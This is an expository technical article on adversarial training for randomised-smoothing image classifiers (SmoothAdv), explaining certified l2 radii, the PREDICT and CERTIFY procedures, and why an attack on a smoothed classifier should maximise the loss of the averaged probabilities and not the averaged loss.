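# Adversarial training for smoothed classifiers and certified l2 robustness

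## Smoothed classifiers, certificates and adversarial training

Adversarial training for smoothed classifiers is a method of training image classifiers whose predictions are provably stable. For a given picture, the user can compute a distance within which no change to the pixels alters the predicted label. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) introduced the method as SmoothAdv in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*. It builds on randomised smoothing, which runs an ordinary neural network on many noisy copies of the picture and returns the most common answer. The proof relies on the size of the majority. SmoothAdv enlarges that majority through adversarial training, an older technique in which a network learns from inputs altered to fool it.

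### Adversarial examples and ordinary adversarial training

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took images that a network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change that would produce a chosen wrong label. They measured the change by its $\ell_2$ norm, or Euclidean length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values. For every network and every sample they tried, they found a misclassified image that was hard to tell from the original by eye. They called such images adversarial examples.

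Random noise harms a classifier far less than a disturbance chosen by the search, and randomised smoothing relies on this difference. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1, a chosen distortion of about 0.06 per pixel reduced accuracy to zero. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but the classifier still got 51% of them right.

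An $\ell_2$ change of 1.0 is enough to move a single pixel value from 0 to 255 on the usual 8-bit scale, or to move a thousand values by 8 each.

The standard way to find adversarial examples is projected gradient descent (PGD). Write $L(\theta, x, y)$ for the loss of a network with weights $\theta$ on image $x$ with true label $y$; a high loss means a confident mistake. The attacker starts from a small perturbation $\delta$, computes the gradient $v$ of the loss with respect to the pixels, takes a step of fixed length $\eta$ uphill, and pulls $\delta$ back whenever it has left the ball of allowed radius $\epsilon$:

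$$\delta \leftarrow \Pi_\epsilon\left(\delta + \eta \frac{v}{\|v\|_2}\right), \qquad \Pi_\epsilon(z) = \frac{\epsilon z}{\max(\epsilon, \|z\|_2)}.$$

After some number of these steps the attacker keeps $x + \delta$. (The name says descent because the attacker descends on the negative of the loss.)

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, had already used a fast one-step attack to supply training examples. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the idea its usual form, a min-max problem:

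$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \right].$$

The attack corresponds to the inner maximum, and training to the outer minimum. In practice, each training step runs PGD against the current network on a batch of images, then updates the weights with an ordinary gradient step computed on the altered images. Danskin's theorem justifies this update when the loss is smooth and the attack finds the true maximum. Neither condition holds for a deep network, but Mądry and colleagues still saw the adversarial loss fall steadily.

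Their results also show that accuracy under attack is only an upper estimate of robustness, since a better attack may lower it. They trained a network adversarially on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and allowed the attack to change every pixel value by up to 8 out of 255. This bounds each pixel separately (the $\ell_\infty$ norm), whereas most of this subject uses $\ell_2$. The network classified 87.3% of clean test images correctly. The same network scored 56.1% under a one-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. When Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around an image, the final losses clustered tightly, which suggests that PGD gets close to the highest loss. They conceded that isolated points with a much higher loss could still exist. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking*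 that PGD only approximates the inner maximum, so training minimises a lower bound on the worst-case loss and gives no guarantee.

Many other defences of the period did worse. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine uncertified defences from a single conference and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. These seven made the network's gradients useless to attacks like PGD without removing the adversarial examples, so attacks designed for these defences could get round them.

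This record pushed part of the field towards certified defences, which return a label, a radius and a proof that no perturbation within that radius changes the label. Proving this directly for a neural network takes a lot of computation. Exact verification of common networks is NP-complete, and Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, noted that no exact method had got beyond networks of about 100,000 activations. That limit ruled out ImageNet, the standard benchmark of full-size photographs in 1,000 classes, and looser methods had not scaled to it either. Smoothing avoids the difficulty because its proof concerns the vote over noisy copies of the input and requires no analysis of the network itself.

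### The base classifier and its smoothed versions

Let $f$ be the base classifier, an ordinary neural network that maps an image to a class. Such a network first produces a probability for every class. Write $F(x)$ for that list of probabilities, so that $f(x)$ is the class with the largest entry in $F(x)$. Now add noise $\varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$, an independent Gaussian draw for every input coordinate, with standard deviation $\sigma$, the noise level. The smoothed classifier $g$ returns the class that $f$ gives most often:

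$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; \mathbb{P}\left(f(x+\varepsilon) = c\right).$$

The soft smoothed classifier $G$ averages the probabilities instead of counting votes:

$$G(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[F(x+\varepsilon)\right].$$

$g$ and $G$ can disagree. Suppose there are two classes, and $f$ picks A on 60% of the noisy copies, each time with a probability of only 0.55, and picks B on the other 40% with a probability of 0.99. Then $g$ returns A, while $G$ gives B a probability of about 0.67. $G$ is useful because it changes gradually with the input and has a gradient to follow, whereas $g$ outputs only a label. The certificate below applies to $g$.

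The noise is much larger than the adversarial perturbations it guards against. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 coordinates, so noise at $\sigma = 0.5$ typically has an $\ell_2$ norm of about 28, while the radii certified at that noise level are below 2. Cohen and colleagues suggest thinking of the noise as drowning out the adversarial perturbation.

### The certified radius

Let $p_A$ be the probability that $f$ returns the top class on a noisy copy of $x$, and $p_B$ the probability of the runner-up. Let $\Phi$ be the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and $\Phi^{-1}$ its inverse. Cohen and colleagues proved that $g$ returns the same class everywhere within $\ell_2$ distance

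$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

of $x$. Earlier guarantees for the same construction, one from differential privacy and one from information theory, gave smaller radii. If there are only two classes, or if one simply lumps all the others together and uses $p_B \le 1 - p_A$, the formula shortens to $R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. With $p_A = 0.9$ and $\sigma = 0.5$, for instance, $\Phi^{-1}(0.9) \approx 1.28$ and the radius is about 0.64.

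The shortest proof uses a smoothness property. For any function $h$ from images to $[0,1]$, let $\hat h(x) = \mathbb{E}[h(x+\varepsilon)]$ be its smoothed version. Then $\Phi^{-1}(\hat h(x))$ is $1/\sigma$-Lipschitz, meaning that it changes by at most $t/\sigma$ when $x$ moves a distance $t$. Salman and colleagues give this proof in an appendix. Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019) proved a corresponding bound in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*, in work on saliency maps, which show which pixels drive a prediction.

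It is enough to treat $\sigma = 1$ and look at the slope of $\hat h$ in an arbitrary direction $u$ of length 1. That slope equals

$$\mathbb{E}\left[h(x+\varepsilon)\,(\varepsilon \cdot u)\right].$$

The expectation gives the slope of $\hat h$ along $u$. For a fixed average value $p = \hat h(x)$, it is largest when $h$ is 1 on the half-space $\varepsilon \cdot u \ge -\Phi^{-1}(p)$ and 0 elsewhere, where the threshold is chosen to make the average $p$. The expectation is then $\phi(\Phi^{-1}(p))$, where $\phi$ is the normal density. By the chain rule, the slope of $\Phi^{-1}(\hat h)$ is the slope of $\hat h$ divided by $\phi(\Phi^{-1}(p))$, so it is at most 1. For a general noise level $\sigma$, rescaling the axes changes this bound to $1/\sigma$.

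The radius $R$ follows from applying the result twice, once with $h = 1$ where $f$ returns class A and once with $h = 1$ where $f$ returns class B. When an attacker moves the image by $\delta$, $\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ falls by at most $\|\delta\|_2/\sigma$ and $\Phi^{-1}(p_B)$ rises by at most the same amount. The two can therefore become equal only if $2\|\delta\|_2/\sigma$ is at least the original gap between them, which means $\|\delta\|_2 \ge R$.

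Using $\Phi^{-1}$ allows larger certified radii. Salman and colleagues also bound the slope of $\hat h$ itself, but that simpler bound certifies a radius of at most about $0.63\sigma$, even when the vote is unanimous. By contrast, $\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ grows without limit as $p_A$ approaches 1.

Cohen and colleagues' original proof used the Neyman–Pearson lemma from hypothesis testing, and it makes plain why nobody can improve the formula without learning more about $f$. Among all base classifiers with the given $p_A$, which one loses the most votes for A when the image shifts by $\delta$? In the two-class case it is a linear classifier whose boundary lies at right angles to $\delta$. For that classifier the probability of A at the shifted point is exactly

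$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right),$$

and this drops below one half as soon as $\|\delta\|_2$ exceeds $R$. So for any perturbation longer than $R$ there is a base classifier with the same class probabilities at $x$ whose smoothed version changes its answer. In this sense the certificate is tight.

A real network may be far from that worst case, so $R$ can be a loose lower bound on the robustness of $g$. Cohen and colleagues construct a base classifier whose smoothed version returns the same class for every input, yet its certificate at one point can be made arbitrarily small. A certificate also guarantees only that the prediction is stable. Brau and colleagues stress that if a model is confidently wrong at $x$, the certificate only ensures that it stays wrong nearby.

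### PREDICT and CERTIFY

Nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly for a neural network, because it is the probability that a noisy input lands in a region whose shape is too complicated to integrate over exactly. Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling, with two procedures that Salman and colleagues reuse unchanged.

PREDICT evaluates $g$ at an image $x$ by running $f$ on $n$ noisy copies of $x$ and counting the votes for the two most frequent classes, $n_A$ and $n_B$. It then tests whether a fair coin could plausibly have produced a split that uneven. If the p-value is at most $\alpha$, PREDICT returns the leading class; otherwise it abstains. The probability that it returns a class other than $g(x)$ is at most $\alpha$, the failure rate. On ImageNet with $\sigma = 0.25$ and $\alpha = 0.001$, it abstained on 12% of test images at $n = 100$ and on 1% at $n = 10{,}000$. These rates are for images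 that were not attacked; an attacker can raise the abstention rate even at points inside the certified radius.

CERTIFY produces the radius, and needs many more samples:

1. Draw a small batch of noisy copies ($n_0 = 100$ in the published experiments) and take the most frequent class as the guess for A.
2. Draw a fresh, large batch ($n = 100{,}000$) and count how often $f$ returns that class.
3. Turn the count into a lower bound $\underline{p_A}$ that holds with probability at least $1 - \alpha$.
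4. If $\underline{p_A} > 1/2$, return the class and the radius $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\underline{p_A})$. Otherwise abstain.

The fresh batch is needed because reusing the first draws would overestimate the probability of a class that won the first count partly by luck. For the third step, Cohen and colleagues use the Clopper–Pearson interval, which inverts the binomial distribution exactly. *Enhanced Estimation Techniques for Certified Radii in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) points out that approximate intervals risk overestimating the margin when probabilities are extreme or samples are few, and an overestimate would invalidate the certificate. Using the lower bound instead of the observed frequency reduces the radius only slightly when the probability is not extreme. If 90,000 of 100,000 votes go to A, the lower bound is about 0.897, and at $\sigma = 0.5$ the radius shrinks from 0.64 to 0.63.

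CERTIFY uses the short form of the radius, which assigns every vote that does not go to A to a single rival. This can understate the radius. With $p_A = 0.45$ and $p_B = 0.2$, the full formula yields a positive radius, about $0.36\sigma$, where CERTIFY must abstain. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) recommends the two-probability version for large noise levels, where votes scatter more, but warns that it needs confidence intervals for several quantities that depend on one another. Cohen and colleagues had found that the votes A loses tend to go mostly to one runner-up, in which case the short form reduces the radius only slightly.

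With $\alpha = 0.001$, CERTIFY has at most a 0.1% chance per image of returning a radius within which $g$ is not constant. Over the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, the expected number of false certificates is therefore at most ten. The usual score for a smoothed classifier is its certified accuracy at radius $r$, which is the share of test inputs that $g$ classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least $r$. Published values are approximate because some certificates may be false, but Cohen and colleagues computed a rigorous lower bound for one ImageNet model and found the difference negligible.

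Certification is slow because it runs the network 100,000 times per image. On the graphics card Cohen and colleagues used, certifying one image took 15 seconds for CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds for ImageNet. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (Voráček, 2024) reduced the number of samples for the narrower task of deciding whether a point is robust at one fixed radius. Brau and colleagues still consider the amount of computation and the probabilistic guarantee the two main obstacles to using the method, whereas networks with a built-in Lipschitz bound can be certified in a single pass.

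Sampling also limits the radius that can be certified. Even if all $n$ noisy copies get the same label, the true $p_A$ might be slightly less than 1. The best lower bound is the value $p$ at which all $n$ copies would still get that label with probability $\alpha$, so $p^n = \alpha$ and $\underline{p_A} = \alpha^{1/n}$. For $n = 100{,}000$ and $\alpha = 0.001$ this is 0.99993, and since $\Phi^{-1}(0.99993) \approx 3.81$, no input can receive a radius above about $3.8\sigma$. A million samples would take ten times the computation and raise the limit only to about $4.35\sigma$.

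### Training with noise, and the choice of sigma

The theorem holds for any $f$, but the radius is useful only if $f$ classifies noisy images well, and a network trained only on clean photographs has not been trained to do this. Cohen and colleagues therefore train the base classifier on images with added Gaussian noise, using the same $\sigma$ as for smoothing. This method, called Gaussian augmentation, is the baseline for what follows.

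They give a short justification for training with noise. The goal is to maximise the logarithm of the vote share of the true class $y$, $\log \mathbb{P}(f(x+\varepsilon) = y)$. Votes have no useful gradient, so they replace votes with probabilities, which gives $\log \mathbb{E}[F(x+\varepsilon)_y]$, the log of $G$'s probability for the true class. Because the logarithm is concave, Jensen's inequality implies that this is at least $\mathbb{E}[\log F(x+\varepsilon)_y]$, which is the negative of the ordinary cross-entropy loss on noisy images. Training with noise therefore raises a lower bound on a soft version of the original objective. Matching the training noise to the smoothing noise also matters. In an experiment with smoothing noise fixed at 0.5, training at any other level lowered certified accuracy, and too little training noise seemed to hurt more than too much.

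For a given $p_A$, the radius is proportional to $\sigma$, but more noise also destroys more of the image, which lowers $p_A$. The certified accuracies that Cohen and colleagues report for CIFAR-10 show both effects. The last row gives the largest radius that can be certified with their sample size, $3.81\sigma$.

| Certified accuracy at radius | Noise level 0.12 | Noise level 0.25 | Noise level 0.50 | Noise level 1.00 |
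|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83% | 77% | 66% | 47% |
| 0.25 | 60% | 61% | 55% | 41% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 42% | 43% | 34% |
| 0.75 | 0% | 25% | 32% | 28% |
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 22% | 22% |
| 1.25 | 0% | 0% | 14% | 17% |
| 1.5 | 0% | 0% | 8% | 14% |
| Largest possible radius | 0.46 | 0.95 | 1.91 | 3.81 |

The row for radius 0 gives the accuracy of $g$ on clean images, which drops from 83% to 47% as the noise grows. But the models with more noise keep some certified accuracy at radii where the others have none. No single $\sigma$ is best at every radius, so published comparisons often pick the best model separately for each radius.

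At $\sigma = 0.25$, a quarter of the test images have certificates of 0.75 or more, but none has a certificate of 1.0 or more. With 100,000 samples, no classifier can be certified beyond a radius of 0.95 at this noise level, so the zero does not show that the model suddenly becomes fragile between 0.75 and 1.0. The same happens on ImageNet, where the model with $\sigma = 0.5$ goes from 29% at radius 1.5 to zero at 2.0.

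Cohen and colleagues suspected that a better training scheme than Gaussian augmentation might exist. Their theorem's certificate holds regardless of how $f$ was trained, so an experimenter can use any training heuristic, including one with no guarantee of its own, and CERTIFY remains valid. Salman and colleagues point out that they offer no new certification method and that their gains come from better base classifiers. Once $\sigma$ and the sample size are fixed, training can change the radius CERTIFY returns only by changing $p_A$. At $\sigma = 0.5$, raising $p_A$ from 0.90 to 0.95 increases the radius from 0.64 to 0.82.

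## The objective an attack on a smoothed classifier should optimise

PGD tries to maximise a function that the attacker chooses. For an ordinary network, the obvious choice is the loss at the perturbed image. For a smoothed classifier, there are at least three candidates with similar formulas, and early attacks used one that can lead to a perturbation that fails.

Write $y$ for the true label and $\delta$ for the perturbation, whose length may not exceed the attack radius $\epsilon$. As before, $\varepsilon$ is the Gaussian noise. The attacker could maximise:

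- the loss of the base classifier at the perturbed image itself, $-\log F(x+\delta)_y$;
- the averaged loss, $\mathbb{E}\left[-\log F(x+\delta+\varepsilon)_y\right]$, which takes the loss on each noisy copy and then the mean;
- the loss of the soft smoothed classifier, $-\log \mathbb{E}\left[F(x+\delta+\varepsilon)_y\right] = -\log G(x+\delta)_y$, which takes the mean probability first and then the logarithm.

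Salman and colleagues call the last of these the SmoothAdv objective. Without noise the three are identical.

Attacking the base classifier at a single point ignores the noise, which at $\sigma = 0.5$ moves a CIFAR-10 image by a distance of about 28. So $f$ could misclassify every image within distance 1 of $x+\delta$ without changing $g(x+\delta)$, because almost no noisy copies land that close.

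The other two objectives both take the noise into account, so it is less obvious why the choice between them matters. Salman and colleagues describe maximising the averaged loss as looking for an adversarial example of $F$ that is robust to Gaussian noise. The SmoothAdv objective instead measures how much probability the smoothed model still assigns to the correct class.

### Averaging the loss and averaging the probability

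Because the logarithm is concave, Jensen's inequality gives

$$\mathbb{E}\left[-\log F(x+\delta+\varepsilon)_y\right] \;\ge\; -\log \mathbb{E}\left[F(x+\delta+\varepsilon)_y\right],$$

with equality only when $F$ gives the true class the same probability on every noise draw. Put another way, the averaged loss is minus the log of the geometric mean of those probabilities, and the SmoothAdv objective is minus the log of their arithmetic mean. A few values close to zero pull a geometric mean down a long way but hardly move an arithmetic mean.

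A two-class example shows how much the rankings can differ. Under perturbation A, the base classifier gives the true class a probability of 0.45 on every noise draw. Under perturbation B, it gives the true class 0.99 on 70% of the draws and 0.001 on the other 30%.

| | Perturbation A | Perturbation B |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged loss | 0.80 | 2.08 |
| SmoothAdv objective | 0.80 | 0.37 |
| Probability $G$ gives the true class | 0.45 | 0.69 |
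| Share of votes for the true class | 0% | 70% |

An attacker who maximises the averaged loss chooses perturbation B, which leaves both $G$ and $g$ returning the right label, even though perturbation A would fool both. The averaged loss is high for B because $F$ is badly wrong on a minority of the draws. Lowering $F$'s probability for the true class on those draws from 0.001 to one in a million doubles the averaged loss to 4.15, but lowers $G$'s probability for the true class by only 0.0003.

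With two classes, $G$ is wrong exactly when the SmoothAdv objective exceeds $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. The averaged loss has no comparable threshold. If the true class has probability 0.001 on a tenth of the draws and 0.99 on the rest, the averaged loss exceeds 0.69 even though $G$ still gives the true class 0.89. With $k$ classes, $G$ is certainly right when the SmoothAdv objective is below $\log 2$ and certainly wrong when it is above $\log k$ (2.30 for CIFAR-10). Between these values, whether $G$ is right depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the other classes.

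The Lipschitz property behind the certificate covers $G$'s probabilities as well as vote shares, so it also limits the SmoothAdv objective. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, write the result as

$$G(x+\delta)_y \;\ge\; \Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(G(x)_y) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right).$$

Suppose $G$ gives the true class probability 0.9 at the clean image, with $\sigma = 0.5$ and an attack radius of 0.5. Then no perturbation within that radius can bring the probability below about 0.61, so the SmoothAdv objective cannot exceed about 0.49. The averaged loss has no such limit because $-\log F$ is unbounded, so it can be very large even at points where $G$ provably keeps its prediction.

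By Jensen's inequality, the averaged loss is an upper bound on the SmoothAdv objective, which is minus the log of the mean probability. Minimising the averaged loss during training pushes down this bound, which is how Cohen and colleagues justified Gaussian augmentation. An attacker needs to raise the objective itself, and raising an upper bound doesn't guarantee that. As *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (2020) describes SmoothAdv training, the attack maximises the SmoothAdv objective, and the weight update then minimises the averaged loss at the resulting image.

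### Which noise draws steer the attack

The gradients show the same difference from the point of view of a single PGD step. Abbreviate $F(x+\delta+\varepsilon)_y$ to $F_y$. Since $\nabla F_y = F_y \nabla \log F_y$, the gradient of the SmoothAdv objective with respect to the perturbation is

$$\nabla\left(-\log \mathbb{E}[F_y]\right) = -\frac{\mathbb{E}[\nabla F_y]}{\mathbb{E}[F_y]} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{F_y}{\mathbb{E}[F_y]}\;\nabla\left(-\log F_y\right)\right].$$

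This is a weighted average of the individual draws' loss gradients, with each weight proportional to the probability $F$ assigns to the true class on that draw. The gradient of the averaged loss is the same expression with every weight equal to 1. For perturbation B, draws with a true-class probability of 0.99 get a weight of 1.43, and those with a probability of 0.001 get a weight of 0.0014.

The weights alone overstate the case a little, because the loss gradients also differ in size. Let the margin be the network's raw score for the true class minus its score for the other class, before the softmax function turns scores into probabilities. In the two-class case,

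$$\nabla\left(-\log F_y\right) = -(1-F_y)\,\nabla(\text{margin}).$$

The averaged loss weights each noise draw in proportion to $1-F_y$, so the draws that $F$ gets badly wrong count most. The SmoothAdv objective weights each draw in proportion to $F_y(1-F_y)$, which is largest at $F_y = 0.5$ and close to zero when $F_y$ is near 0 or 1, so the draws near the decision boundary count most.

If the margin's gradient has the same length on every draw, then at perturbation B the 30% of draws that $F$ already misclassifies account for about 98% of the total weight in the gradient of the averaged loss. Under the SmoothAdv objective, the 70% that $F$ still classifies correctly account for about 96% of it. These are the draws the attacker has to make $F$ misclassify to change the majority.

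When $F_y$ varies little between noise draws, all the weights are close to 1 and the two gradients nearly agree. The choice of objective therefore matters most when the noise makes the network's confidence vary widely. Neither gradient has a closed form for a neural network, so the attacker has to estimate either one from a limited number of noise draws.

### Attacking G in order to fool g

The certificate applies to $g$, but the SmoothAdv objective is defined on $G$. Kaur and colleagues call these two constructions hard and soft smoothing, respectively. The attacker uses $G$ because it has a usable gradient. The vote share that determines $g$ also changes smoothly with $\delta$, but differentiating through $f$ gives zero almost everywhere.

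Salman and colleagues also reach the same objective by starting from $g$. Let $L(x)$ be the list of raw scores, so that $f$ returns the class with the largest entry. A vote is then a function of the scores that equals 1 for the winning class and 0 for the others. They replace this step function with a softmax that has an adjustable sharpness $\beta$ (the inverse temperature):

$$\zeta_\beta(L)_y = \frac{e^{\beta L_y}}{\sum_c e^{\beta L_c}}.$$

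As $\beta$ grows, $\zeta_\beta$ approaches the step function, and its average over the noise approaches the true vote share. At $\beta = 1$, $\zeta_\beta$ is the network's ordinary output $F$, so minimising its average means minimising $G(x+\delta)_y$. Maximising $-\log G(x+\delta)_y$ gives the same optimal perturbation.

Salman and colleagues expected a larger $\beta$ to make the best solution better but harder to find, and they left open whether some value above 1 would give stronger attacks. The earlier example in which $g$ and $G$ disagree illustrates this trade-off. Suppose the true class narrowly wins 60% of the votes and heavily loses the other 40%. At $\beta = 1$ its soft average is 0.33, so an attacker who looks only at $G$ would believe the attack had worked, although $g$ still returns the right label. As $\beta$ grows, the average crosses one half at about $\beta = 8$ and tends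 to 0.6, the real vote share. But at $\beta = 8$ the slope of the softmax on the confident draws is around $10^{-15}$, so those draws give the attacker almost no gradient.

A perturbation can thus fool $G$ without fooling $g$ when the true class wins most draws narrowly and loses the rest heavily. With two classes, this cannot happen once $G(x+\delta)_y$ is below 0.25. $F$ gives the true class at least one half on every draw that class wins, so its vote share is at most $2G(x+\delta)_y$, which is then less than half. The SmoothAdv objective must exceed 0.69 to fool $G$, and a value above 1.39 guarantees that the vote changes too. With ten classes, the same argument requires $G(x+\delta)_y$ to be below 0.01, which makes the guarantee much less useful.

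The opposite mismatch also occurs. If the true class gets a probability of 0.45 on the 60% of draws it loses and 0.99 on the 40% it wins, then $g$ is wrong while $G$ still gives the true class about 0.67. An attacker guided by $G$ may miss such a perturbation.

The first mismatch is a minor problem for the attacker, because running PREDICT on the final image shows whether $g$'s prediction changed. Salman and colleagues score their attacks this way and report that attacking $G$ finds good adversarial examples for $g$. The second mismatch is harder to deal with, because the attacker cannot test a perturbation that the attack never tries.

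If the defender deploys $G$ itself, there is no mismatch. In *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022) studied classifiers that apply random image transformations such as blurring, rotation and added noise, then average the resulting probabilities. They found that averaging worked better than a majority vote. Soft smoothing can also be certified, but Kaur and colleagues noted in 2019 that no paper had yet studied it as a certified defence. Certifying it requires a different confidence interval, because each draw contributes a number between 0 and 1 rather than a yes or no.

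### What expectation over transformation averages

The averaged loss was first used in this field as a precaution. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2018) proved the information-theoretic guarantee that Cohen and colleagues later improved, and they also tested their models against real attacks. They worried that randomness in the defence might spoil the attacker's gradients and make the models look more robust than they were, so they averaged the gradient of the loss over many noise draws, which amounts to gradient ascent on the averaged loss. They still saw a noticeable gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack, and suggested that either the bound was loose or the attacks were too weak.

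Cohen and colleagues followed their recipe, with 20 steps of PGD and 1,000 noise draws per step. They conceded in the same appendix that this was not the objective of interest. An attack succeeds only if another class receives at least as many votes as the true one, and the averaged loss does not measure that. They left effective attacks on smoothed classifiers to others. Salman and colleagues think these attacks are weak because of the objective. Noise in the gradient estimate is unlikely to be the cause, since each step used 1,000 draws.

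Li and colleagues took the averaging from expectation over transformation (EOT), a general recipe for attacking randomised defences. The name doesn't specify which quantity the attacker should average. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) invented EOT in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* to make objects that fool a classifier from many viewpoints. In 100 photographs of their best-known object, a 3D-printed turtle with an altered surface pattern, the classifier called it a rifle 82 times and a turtle twice. To design the pattern, they maximised $\mathbb{E}[\log F_t]$, where $t$ is the target class (here, rifle) and the average is over random viewpoints, lighting and camera noise.

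This is also an average of logarithms, but by Jensen's inequality $\mathbb{E}[\log F_t]$ is a lower bound on $\log \mathbb{E}[F_t]$, so raising it raises the guaranteed minimum for the average probability of the target class. For the two perturbations in the table, with the wrong class as the target, the averaged log-probability is $-0.60$ for A and $-3.22$ for B, so the attacker correctly chooses A. The value for A is also above $-\log 2$, which proves that $G$ now predicts the target. Averaging logarithms is therefore safe when the attacker raises the probability of a chosen class, but unreliable when the attacker only tries to lower the probability of the true class, as Li and colleagues and Cohen and colleagues did.

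Later descriptions of EOT average different quantities. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, the attacker optimises $\mathbb{E}[f(t(x))]$, where $t$ is now the random transformation and $f$ returns class probabilities. Taken literally and applied to Gaussian noise, this is the average probability in $G$, and lowering it for the true class is equivalent to maximising the SmoothAdv objective. Yet Li and colleagues cite this paper for averaging loss gradients. *Stochastic Security* (2020) averages the logits, the classifier's raw scores, and mentions probabilities as an alternative. The EOT tool in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), a software library, averages whatever gradients the classifier supplies, so an attack that uses loss gradients increases the average loss.

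The averaged loss also remained in use after the criticism. *Towards Robustness against Unsuspicious Adversarial Examples* (2020) adapts its attack to randomised smoothing by maximising the expected loss under noise. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) uses another randomised defence to make the general point that EOT is not enough unless the attacker also adapts the objective.

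Sitawarin and colleagues provide an independent comparison, although they tested a defence that uses many kinds of transformation, with the perturbation bounded separately at each pixel. They found that the cross-entropy of the averaged probabilities, which is the SmoothAdv form, made a stronger attack than the usual EOT. Averaging the logits worked better still. On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the defence kept 71% accuracy against the EOT baseline and 6% against their full attack. On CIFAR-10 the figures were much closer, at 34% and 30%. The full attack also uses a different optimiser, so these differences can't be attributed to the objective alone. They explain the full attack's success by the variance of the gradients.

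Averaged logits have no exact link to the prediction of $G$ or $g$, so their success suggests that an objective that is easier to optimise can beat one that matches the prediction more closely. In the two-class example, the average margin is $-0.20$ for A and $+1.14$ for B, which ranks them correctly. But if the correct class's probability on the bad draws of B falls from 0.001 to one in a million, B's average margin drops to $-0.93$, and the attacker again chooses the perturbation that fails.

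## Estimating the attack's gradient from noise samples

The gradient of the SmoothAdv objective is $-\mathbb{E}[\nabla F_y]/\mathbb{E}[F_y]$, where $F_y$ stands for $F(x+\delta+\varepsilon)_y$ and both expectations are over the noise $\varepsilon$. For CIFAR-10, each expectation is an integral over 3,072 dimensions with no closed form. Integrating numerically on a grid is infeasible, since even two points per coordinate would require $2^{3072}$ runs of the network. The attack can instead average over $m$ independent noise samples, which gives an error that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{m}$ in any number of dimensions. The constant factor in this error can still depend on the dimension, as it does for one of the two estimators below.

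### The plug-in estimator

Salman and colleagues draw $m$ noise vectors $\varepsilon_1, \dots, \varepsilon_m$, put the sample average in place of the expectation, and differentiate the result:

$$\nabla\left(-\log \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m F(x+\delta+\varepsilon_i)_y\right) = \sum_{i=1}^m w_i\,\nabla\left(-\log F_i\right), \qquad w_i = \frac{F_i}{\sum_j F_j}.$$

Here $F_i$ is short for $F(x+\delta+\varepsilon_i)_y$, the probability of the true class on draw $i$. The same $\delta$ appears in every term, so the attacker looks for one perturbation that works across all the draws. In code, the attacker averages the output probabilities, takes the logarithm and backpropagates, which produces the weights $w_i$ automatically.

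As in the exact gradient, draws that $F$ already gets badly wrong receive almost no weight when other draws are still classified correctly.

With a single draw, the formula reduces to $\nabla(-\log F_1)$, which is also a one-draw estimate of the averaged loss's gradient. An attacker who sets $m = 1$ therefore gets no benefit from choosing the right objective.

### Bias and the number of draws

The plug-in estimator converges to the true gradient as $m$ grows, but for any fixed $m$ it is biased, meaning that its average over many sets of draws differs from the true gradient. The bias arises because the estimator applies the logarithm, a nonlinear function, to a sampled average; a linear function would not cause it. Rainforth, Cornish and colleagues (2017) show in *On Nesting Monte Carlo Estimators* that nonlinear functions of sampled averages cause this bias in general.

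A short expansion gives the size of the effect on the objective. Let $\mu$ and $s^2$ be the mean and variance of $F_y$ over the noise, and write the sample mean as $\mu + Y$, where $Y$ has mean zero and variance $s^2/m$. Then

$$-\log(\mu+Y) \approx -\log\mu - \frac{Y}{\mu} + \frac{Y^2}{2\mu^2}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \mathbb{E}\left[-\log(\mu+Y)\right] \approx -\log\mu + \frac{s^2}{2m\mu^2}.$$

The sampled objective is biased upward by an amount that shrinks like $1/m$. *Importance Weighting and Variational Inference* (Domke and Sheldon, 2018) proves that this scaling is exact in the limit of large $m$, under mild conditions. The bias is large when the network's confidence varies a lot between noise draws, so with few draws the attacker can raise the sampled objective partly by making $F$ more variable.

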